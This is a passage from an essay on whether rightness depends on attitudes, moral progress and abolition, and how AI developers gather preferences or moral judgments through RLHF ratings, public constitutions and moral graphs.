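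On Scanlon's original test, an enslaved person's objection to slavery outweighs an owner's objection to abolition, however many owners there are. Anderson, also a contractualist, holds that right principles are ones "we can will together." She therefore treats resistance as part of the argument. When enslaved people left the plantation without a pass, broke tools, or killed and ate the owner's pig, they were in effect declaring that they did not accept the system.

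But an unrestricted veto would not abolish slavery, because the planters could veto abolition. Scanlon avoids this by counting only reasonable rejections. Harman's theory helps less, because people with little power to threaten or reward others may be outside the agreement. A reformer among the free could then be right only if she could show that their agreement already ruled slavery out.

Anderson thinks that one or two people saying they dislike slavery shows little, but that hundreds of thousands organizing against it is strong evidence that people cannot will it together. That conclusion could have been true before they organized, so a lone abolitionist could have been right.

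### Enoch's challenge

Each of these filters gives some attitudes more authority than others. Enoch (2005) challenges philosophers who think that attitudes make things right or good to justify this difference in *Why idealize?*. He considers several possible answers, which Sobel (2009) summarizes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* before giving his own.

Enoch compares improving our attitudes to repairing a watch. We charge the battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a working watch shows it more accurately. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and we would not have this reason to charge the battery. Similarly, realists can easily explain why we should trust informed and impartial people, who are better at detecting what is right. Someone who thinks that attitudes make acts right cannot use this explanation.

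She could answer that filters give the right verdicts. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that they do, but says a theory needs some other reason in its favor, because many theories could match the same verdicts. The reformer test is vulnerable to this objection. If we add a filter only so that the woman in 1958 can be right, we are adjusting the theory to fit an answer we already had.

Lewis suggested a different answer. When we are unsure of a thing's value, he said, we already try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, perhaps without noticing, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He makes an exception for revisionary theories, which admit that our ordinary ideas about value are confused and propose replacements. Sobel thinks this exception weakens Enoch's conclusion considerably, since Lewis and many others meant their theories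 to be revisionary in this way.

Sobel's own answer is that we discount a desire when it is a poor match for its object. Someone may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. We can discount her desire for this reason without any prior view about which marriages are good for her. Similarly, researchers running a careful taste test have people cleanse their palates between ice creams, so that each person responds to the flavor itself and not to a lingering taste such as toothpaste. The researchers can do this without knowing which flavor anyone will like best.

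Enoch also argued that people who base a person's good on her desires should start with her actual desires, because only these connect her good to her as she is. Sobel is unconvinced, because butter pecan ice cream already suits someone who would love it once she tried it. Most of us also ask locals about restaurants without feeling that the desires we form afterward are alien to us.

Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and others have looked for a position in between. Dale Dorsey argues that basing a person's good on her attitudes does require idealizing those attitudes, but not in the way most defenders have supposed.

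### Whether the filters depend on attitudes

Sobel defends idealization only for well-being, though he thinks the defense extends to reasons for action. If we apply his defense to rightness, it supports some filters on attitudes better than others.

It works well for information. Someone who approves of slavery because he thinks slaves are content approves of an arrangement that does not exist. Correcting him requires facts about slaves' lives, not a moral standard. But it is unclear how much one person can know in this way. Sobel himself once argued that nobody can fully appreciate every possible first kiss, since someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience one as a first. It would be at least as hard for one person to appreciate both a lifetime as an owner and a lifetime as a slave.

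Consistency does not obviously require an outside standard either. If a person approves and disapproves of the same thing in the same respect, his attitudes do not settle whether it is right, so one of them has to change. Chappell suggests that an idealized self might have certain attitudes because they form the most unified and coherent set. But coherence does not determine which attitude to give up, and as Singer and Scanlon illustrate, people can reach different coherent sets.

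Impartiality is harder to defend in Sobel's way. A planter might know exactly what slavery is like for the people he owns and want the profits anyway. His desire is for slavery as it is, so it isn't a poor match for its object. A defender of mind-dependent rightness needs a different reason to set it aside.

She could say that the planter's wish for profit is the wrong kind of attitude, because rightness depends on moral attitudes, which people hold from an impartial standpoint. Similarly, leaving people's favorite foods out of a survey of musical taste does not bias the results. This seems a good reply to Enoch, since choosing which kind of attitude matters is different from correcting a faulty one.

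But suppose the planter also approves of slavery from what he takes to be an impartial standpoint, having considered the interests of every free person. The defender might find something in the planter's other attitudes that commits him to counting the interests of the people he owns as well. For example, he may blame them for theft, and so treat them as people who can understand and follow moral rules. If he has no such attitude, she has to say that everyone's interests matter whether or not he thinks so. That principle could still come from other people's attitudes, but the free majority in a slave society may not accept it, and relying on those who do seems to presuppose that it is correct. Harsanyi's ban on malicious preferences faces the same difficulty. So a theory can pass the reformer test without an independent standard when the majority is ignorant or inconsistent, but passing is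 harder when the majority does not care about the people it harms.

### Whether approval could have made slavery right

A related objection is that if attitudes make acts right, slavery would have been right had everyone approved of it. Simon Blackburn, a noncognitivist, gives an influential reply in *Spreading the Word* (1984). He tries to show that noncognitivists are entitled to talk about moral truth much as realists do. He treats "If we approved of it, it would be right" as a moral judgment, and a bad one. Anyone who accepts it counts approval among the features that make an act right, whereas a decent person thinks slavery is wrong because of what it does to people. When we judge an imagined society that approves of slavery, we use the attitudes we have, not the ones we would have if we lived there.

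Blackburn can say this because he thinks that calling slavery wrong expresses an attitude, not that attitudes make acts wrong. The view that attitudes do make acts wrong seems to imply the objectionable sentence. Arbital avoids this implication by tying "right" to the attitudes we actually have, once idealized, so that slavery remains wrong even in imagined societies that love it. Lewis considered a similar move but thought it seemed to make the worry harder to express without removing it. Like the imagined people who would value cruelty, a society that approved of slavery even on reflection could make the same move to defend its own view.

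Andy Egan raised another difficulty for Blackburn in 2007. Blackburn explains worrying that I may be wrong as worrying that I would give up my opinion if my outlook improved. Egan asks about an opinion that I would keep through every change I would consider an improvement. I can think that somebody else's opinion of this sort is mistaken, but on Blackburn's account it seems I cannot think this about my own. If a reformer told me that such an opinion of mine was wrong, I could not coherently suspect that the reformer was right.

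Arbital shows why such mistakes might matter to AI designers. If the ancient Greeks had told a superintelligence what to do, they might have asked for personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle, and their descendants would have had to live with the request. Arbital suggests that they should instead have noticed that people sometimes change their minds, and looked for an instruction that allowed for this. Extrapolating their wishes could have corrected the request if they admired such deaths only because they had overlooked something, but not if their admiration would have survived reflection.

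### Progress without realism

If there are no moral facts independent of attitudes, anyone who calls abolition progress needs to explain why it was more than a change. Wilson, in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, proposes that it was a case of learning. She rejects both the view that slavery broke a timeless moral law and the view that we differ from ancient slaveholders only as fashions differ. On her account, one set of beliefs and practices is better than another if moving to it would be learning and moving back would be a loss of knowledge. Over centuries, people learned that slavery is wrong through discussion, observation, protest and experiment.

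Wilson does not count every difference as progress. Some societies care for old people within the family and others in care homes, and she doubts that humanity could learn that one system is better. The distinction is plausible, but her account needs a way to tell learning from other changes of mind. Her main reason for saying that ancient slavery was wrong is that otherwise we would have learned nothing about it since, and she thinks we plainly have. This argument would not persuade someone who doubted that we had learned anything.

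Anderson's work is more helpful because it describes how learning might happen. She follows the philosopher John Dewey, who wanted people to test moral principles by living under them and seeing whether the results satisfied everyone concerned. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) uses as test cases Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and other societies that had to find a new way to organize work after slavery. Freed people's disputes over the terms of their labor shaped how their societies understood freedom. Anderson argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can take part.

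On this account, whether a change of opinion is progress depends partly on how it came about. The case for calling abolition progress is stronger because enslaved people helped to bring it about and because it exposed false claims about their lives. Researchers could apply the same approach to the Gallup figures by finding out whether people changed their minds after listening to the couples concerned or for some unrelated reason. The approach is limited because animals and future generations cannot take part, and it still assumes that everyone affected ought to have a say.

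Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), try to describe progress without settling whether moral realism is true. One of their main examples is inclusion, the extension of basic moral status to people previously excluded, such as slaves or foreigners. They argue that evolution did not fix human morality as tribal. People tend to exclude outsiders when they see signs of threat, such as scarcity or disease, and can become more inclusive when they feel secure. This would explain why inclusion came late and why people can reverse it. Their theory explains how such changes are possible, but we still judge them to be improvements because of our confidence in particular cases like abolition.

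Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) compares moral progress to progress in medicine, which can cure diseases without a picture of perfect health. Moral progress consists in solving problems, not in approaching a final truth. Slavery was a problem for enslaved people long before most free people recognized it, so a reformer could be right to call it one. For Kitcher, a complaint identifies a real problem if it would hold up in a well-informed conversation that included everyone affected and in which they tried to understand one another. This filter again requires everyone's inclusion, and a planter who did not care about enslaved people would need some reason to join the conversation.

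Abolitionism may have taken hold only once, and partly because of a war, which gives us some reason to be less confident that informed people would always have come to oppose slavery. According to the summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast with the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, people in many civilizations questioned slavery, and slaves sometimes attacked it, but no lasting campaign succeeded until the British one. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, links its timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. But rare circumstances can also draw attention to something people could have noticed earlier, and enslaved people had been objecting for centuries.

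## Asking people for preferences or for moral judgments when training AI

Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of marriages between Black and white people, not whether they wanted such a marriage themselves. Companies that train AI systems on people's answers also have to choose which question to ask, and the same people may give conflicting answers to different questions.

### Consumers and citizens

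The philosopher Mark Sagoff studied such conflicts in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He describes asking his students about Mineral King, a remote valley in California where the US Forest Service had approved Disney's plan for a ski resort. Few students had visited the valley or expected to while it stayed wild, but many said they would go if Disney built the resort. He then asked whether the government had been right to approve the resort, and nearly all said no.

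Sagoff argues that the students answered as consumers when they said where they would like to ski, and as citizens when they judged what the country should do with the valley. He admits to the same split, since he hates riding the bus but votes for politicians who would tax gasoline to pay for public transportation. The students did not contradict themselves, and neither do the four villagers who want the reservoir but think building it would be wrong.

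An economist could add the two answers together by asking each student what she would pay to ski at Mineral King and what she would pay to keep it wild. Sagoff thinks an economist who did this would misunderstand the second answer. A student who says that the government has betrayed a public trust is making a claim that others can dispute, and the amount she would pay does not affect whether it is true. He adds that economists exempt their own opinions from this treatment, since nobody suggests settling whether policy should be efficient by asking what economists would pay for efficient policy.

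This is a strong objection to adding up what people would pay, but it does not show how citizens should decide when they disagree. Sagoff's students were almost unanimous. If half of them had approved of the resort and discussion had not resolved the disagreement, they would probably have needed a vote. The economist can also reply that students can condemn a resort in a classroom without giving up a ski trip.

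Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) explains why a record of people's choices does not separate their preferences from their moral judgments. Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If it upsets you that somebody is being tortured, you act from sympathy when you help to stop it, and doing so also serves your own welfare. If it does not upset you, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. A committed person may choose something that she expects to leave her worse off.

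In Sen's illustration, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. "The smaller one," says the first. The second replies that the first boy has nothing to complain about, because he got the smaller one. Sen points out that the first boy would have lost nothing if he had wanted the small apple out of sympathy. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, while still wanting the large one.

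Someone who watched the first boy take the small apple would wrongly conclude that he preferred it. A utility scale built from his choices would contain the same error, even though Harsanyi distinguished people's ethical preferences from their subjective ones. To avoid this, Sen describes a person by several rankings of the options, such as one for her own welfare and one for what she thinks is right, and a ranking of those rankings. This resembles Frankfurt's and Lewis's idea that people have desires about their desires.

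### Cars people approve of but would not buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported a gap like the one in Sagoff's classroom. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, they ran six online surveys of Americans about self-driving cars that must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice their own passengers. Participants generally thought the sacrifice was more moral when it saved more lives, but preferred to buy a car that would protect them.

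| Study | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a family member to save more people? | Median of 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
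| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy a car if the government required it to minimize deaths? | Median of 21, against 59 without the requirement |

In study 2, only 23% of participants morally approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of people the car could save. In study 4, participants divided 100 points among several programs. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program to buy.

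Sagoff's students thought the resort was wrong and wanted the government to stop it, whereas most of the people surveyed about cars thought the sacrifice was right but did not want the law to require it. A person's moral judgment about an act can therefore differ both from what she wants for herself and from the policy she supports.

Manufacturers who followed the purchase answers would sell cars that protect their passengers. Harsanyi's sum would not support that design, because it also counts the lives of pedestrians, who are not buying the car. So the gap in these surveys is partly between moral judgment and personal preference, and partly between a market, which counts only buyers, and a sum that includes everyone affected.

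The size of the gap is less certain. The participants earned 25 cents each and were imagining a purchase that almost nobody could make in 2015. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinions might change. A commentary also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the scenarios gave only partial information and that the questions did not fully capture people's willingness to buy. It proposes asking everyone two matching questions, one about buying such a car and one about wanting others to buy it.

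Later work has found that people's moral judgments are less selfish than the purchase answers might suggest. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, found a "surprisingly high willingness" to sacrifice oneself in driving dilemmas. According to *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Frank and colleagues asked some people to judge as passengers and others as pedestrians. The passengers were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most still favored sacrificing the passenger. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* cites Martin and colleagues' suggestion that the conflict may disappear if people consider both positions. These findings are more about what people judge right than what they would buy, so they do not disprove the gap in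 purchases.

Polling also gives different moral answers in different places. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* notes that in the Moral Machine experiment, a very large online survey, people in a "Western" group of countries preferred saving the most lives much more strongly than people in an "Eastern" group, who more strongly preferred saving pedestrians. A manufacturer that asked only for moral judgments would still have to decide whose to follow.

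Researchers have since put the same questions to AI systems. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a car on a bridge that can either hit 20 pedestrians or swerve into the river with the reader and a family member inside. The questions are which course is more moral, how the car should weigh its passengers against the number of lives saved, and how likely the reader would be to buy a car that stays on course. If people's answers followed the pattern in the surveys, training a model on answers to the first question would teach it to swerve, while training it on answers to the last would teach it to stay on course.

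### Which preferences to leave out

Even someone who counts preferences may not want to count all of them. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished people's preferences about what they themselves will enjoy or have (personal preferences) from their preferences about what other people should have (external preferences).

In one of Dworkin's examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater. Fifty residents want the theater for themselves and 40 want the pool. Another 20 would use neither, but they admire athletes and think the swimmers should have their pool. The theater wins 50 to 40 on personal preferences alone, but the pool wins 60 to 50 when all preferences count. He thinks the second total counts the swimmers twice, because each benefits from her own wish and from other people's approval of it. Contempt for a group has the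 reverse effect. If a racist's wish that scarce medicine should go to white patients counts, a Black patient's chance of getting it depends partly on how much others respect him. Utilitarianism appeals to many people because it counts everyone equally, but it doesn't do so if it includes such wishes.

Harsanyi's ban on hostile preferences is narrower. Without it, the preferences of a large enough crowd of sadists could justify torturing one person. He argued that utilitarianism rests on good will toward everybody, so it cannot require us to help one person hurt another. The sadist is still a member of the moral community, and his other preferences count as much as anyone's, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded.

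The two filters give different results in the valley. At least three of the four villagers who oppose the flood would gain from it, so their opposition is an external preference. Dworkin's filter removes it and leaves the personal preferences, which favor flooding by 4 to 1. Harsanyi's filter keeps their opposition, because wanting to spare a neighbor isn't malicious. Dworkin's filter therefore discards the racist's judgments and also the judgments that Sagoff thinks citizens should act on.

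This is not a flaw if the purpose is only to measure what people stand to gain or lose. But a theory that makes rightness depend on attitudes needs a reason to treat people equally, and the belief that everyone should count equally is itself an attitude about how others should fare. If the filter removes all such attitudes, the reason for the filter has to come from somewhere else.

The distinction between personal and external preferences is also hard to apply. A person who wants other people's cars to swerve has a preference about others, but she may want this for her own safety because she often walks to work. Dworkin doubted that a democracy could separate the two kinds of preference, since a vote does not show the voter's reasons. He saw individual rights as a remedy because they exclude from the vote the decisions that external preferences are most likely to corrupt. Someone who trains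 an AI on people's choices faces the same difficulty in telling the two kinds of preference apart.

### What training on ratings computes

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two responses to the same request and choose one. A program called a reward model learns from many such choices to score responses, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

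The usual method assumes that raters choose response *a* over response *b* with a probability that depends on the two scores, written *u*:

P(*a* over *b*) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as *a*'s score rises further above *b*'s. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited data and raters who compare every pair equally often, these scores rank the responses by Borda count, the voting rule that awards points for each place in a ranking. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the average proportion of comparisons it wins against the other responses. If a response won more often than its score predicted, raising the score would improve the fit. So at the best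 fit, its predicted and actual win rates match, apart from a small adjustment that stops the scores from growing without limit. Every response faces the same rivals, and a higher score always predicts more wins, so responses that win more often have higher scores.

If the five villagers who ranked three options for the two valleys acted as raters, leaving both valleys dry would win 60% of its comparisons, damming the next valley 50% and flooding this one 40%. The options' Borda points of 11, 10 and 9 put them in the same order. The reward model also has the Borda count's faults. The two bird lovers' favorite option lost first place when they changed their minds about flooding, and they could have kept it there by hiding the change. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have the same incentive to misreport what they think.

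Another problem is that a comparison does not show how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their ratings whether to mention Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, which leaves each of them 1 unit worse off, while each of the others is 10 units better off. Mentioning the grants produces an average gain of 1.2 units, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving them out, so the chatbot learns not to mention them.

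If raters' opinions scatter around the average in the same way for every response, the Borda count generally ranks responses as average utility does. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. Comparisons contain less information than the separate utility scales that Sen had already found insufficient. The missing information is not always a disadvantage, because a method that responded to strength of feeling could let a few fanatics prevail.

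Raters may also be answering different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input does not include which question a rater answered. To find out what the model learned, they tested it on ordinary requests and on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

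| Ratings used in training | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the response that raters found more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both together, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both sets of ratings preferred the harmful response about a quarter of the time. For the last row, the researchers trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each response, with a wider range when ratings conflict. They then judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range. This nearly halved how often the model preferred the harmful response, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary requests by two points. The cautious score works somewhat like comparing only the worst places, because one serious objection can give a response a low score even if most raters like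 it. The researchers chose it because it made the model safer, not because the raters had asked for it.

### Ratings as evidence about a standard

The theorem shows how RLHF combines answers, but not what the answers are about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most of these answers are judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind", which researchers wrongly describe as preferences. A rater who has to pick the less harmful of two responses judges how well each one meets a standard, not which one she would enjoy. Her answer is then evidence about what is harmless, as a guess is evidence about the number of beans in a jar, and developers use it to teach the AI an approximation of the standard.

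Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Most people might say yes, which is good evidence about what they would enjoy but poor evidence about whether the chatbot should write the stories, because the question leaves out the writers who own them. The researchers suggest that developers might give copyright holders a veto, and think one could defend this either on Scanlon's principles or as a policy that everyone would prefer on reflection.

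If ratings are evidence, there is still a reason to count them, but a different one. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that if each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 84% of the time. But counting makes the result less reliable if most raters share a blind spot. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this problem for demeaning images and slurs that most raters do not notice. They suggest developers could rely more on the people such content harms, who tend to know more about its effects.

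Their description fits raters who follow written instructions about harmlessness better than it fits the students in the Pell Grant example, who are just saying what they want to see. The same training method handles both cases, so developers have to look at the question they asked raters to know whether they have collected preferences or moral judgments.

The role of ratings also depends on where the standard comes from. If harmlessness is independent of people's attitudes, ratings can only help us discover it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate and agree on its standards, a proposal close to contractualism. Ratings would then be evidence about a standard that does depend on people's attitudes, but through what they had agreed to rather than how many raters chose each response.

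### Letting the public vote on principles

Other researchers ask people for general principles instead of ratings of particular responses. They build on Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which a language model uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, to compare responses. These comparisons replace many of the human ratings in training the chatbot.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had members of the public write the constitution. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements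 they thought unsuitable, 275 were left.

The researchers selected statements by how much support they had in each of two groups, rather than by overall majority. A program sorted the voters into these groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the proportion of each group that agreed and multiplied the two proportions. Suppose 80% of a group of 700 people and 40% of a group of 300 agree with a statement. It scores only 0.32, although 680 of the 1,000 people agree. A statement that 86% of each group accepts scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723.

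*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process "a kind of rule by the majority." The process clearly relies on counting again, but its rule protects minorities more than that phrase suggests. The rule also violates two of May's conditions. It isn't neutral, because a statement and its opposite can both fall short of the cutoff, and it isn't anonymous, because a vote in the smaller group changes the score more than a vote in the larger one.

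About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two chatbots that differed only in their constitutions. The chatbots did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

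On political questions, however, the chatbot with the public's constitution gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions than the other chatbot's, for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because that chatbot more often declined to give an opinion, probably because of the principles about impartiality. If so, the public wanted a chatbot that would not repeat the public's opinions. Like Sagoff's students, people can hold an opinion and also think that someone in a particular role should not act on it.

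These results are only indirect evidence that the chatbot follows the public's principles, because the researchers did not measure this directly. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a particular principle in it. The participants also did not vote on what the chatbot should do when two principles conflict, which the researchers left to the model.

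### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, think statements of this kind are too vague to guide an AI. For example, the public voted for a statement that the AI should always do the right thing. They also reject averaging people's values, taking the most popular ones, or looking for those on which different groups agree, because people's values improve as they learn and looking for the middle would discard the improvement.

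Their alternative is a "moral graph," which they tested with 500 Americans representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests that a chatbot might receive, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what they pay attention to when they make similar choices, and wrote a short description of the value behind those choices. One value might be helping someone to find people in their life with more experience.

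Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who move from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers picked the winners with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. It gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from other values with high scores. A value can therefore win even if most participants never compared it directly with its rivals.

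| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants who felt that the process represented them well | 89.1% |
| Participants who thought their value had ended up in a fair position | 89% |
| Participants who said they had learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |
| Median time to complete the process | 15 minutes |

Klingefjord and colleagues also found some evidence that the method favors values held by people with relevant experience, without anyone having to decide beforehand which participants are experts. Among women who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy." As participants added more arrows, this value rose toward the top of the PageRank scores, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly.

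The question about wisdom comes closer to asking for a moral judgment than a question about which response someone likes. But the method still counts answers, first when a majority decides whether to draw an arrow and again when PageRank combines the arrows. The majority could also be reacting to the stories, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could influence the results. Participants might also have approved of a story about the opposite change.

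The interviews also filter out some of the judgments that mattered to Sagoff. If a participant began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder," the chatbot asked about choices in his own life until he described a personal value. Klingefjord and colleagues regard statements that justify one political arrangement over another as ideological, and think many conflicts disappear once people look at the values behind such statements. That may be true of many slogans, but Sagoff's students were making a political judgment when they said the government should not have approved the resort, and a description of what they look for in a vacation would not have replaced it.

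The graph contained one small cycle, a loop of values in which each is judged wiser than the last, and the researchers ignored its arrows. They expect such cycles where people's interests really conflict, and suggest that developers could build separate models for different people or use another method, such as voting. So voting may still be used where people disagree most. The researchers had not yet trained a chatbot on the graph, so the results show that participants accepted the process but not whether they would accept what an AI did with it.

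In August 2025 OpenAI also published *Collective alignment*, a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. Participants ranked possible answers to contested requests, and the company compared their rankings with rankings based on its Model Spec, the document that describes the behavior it intends. It reported that people largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. Counting responses identified the disagreements, but OpenAI's staff decided which of them called for a change.
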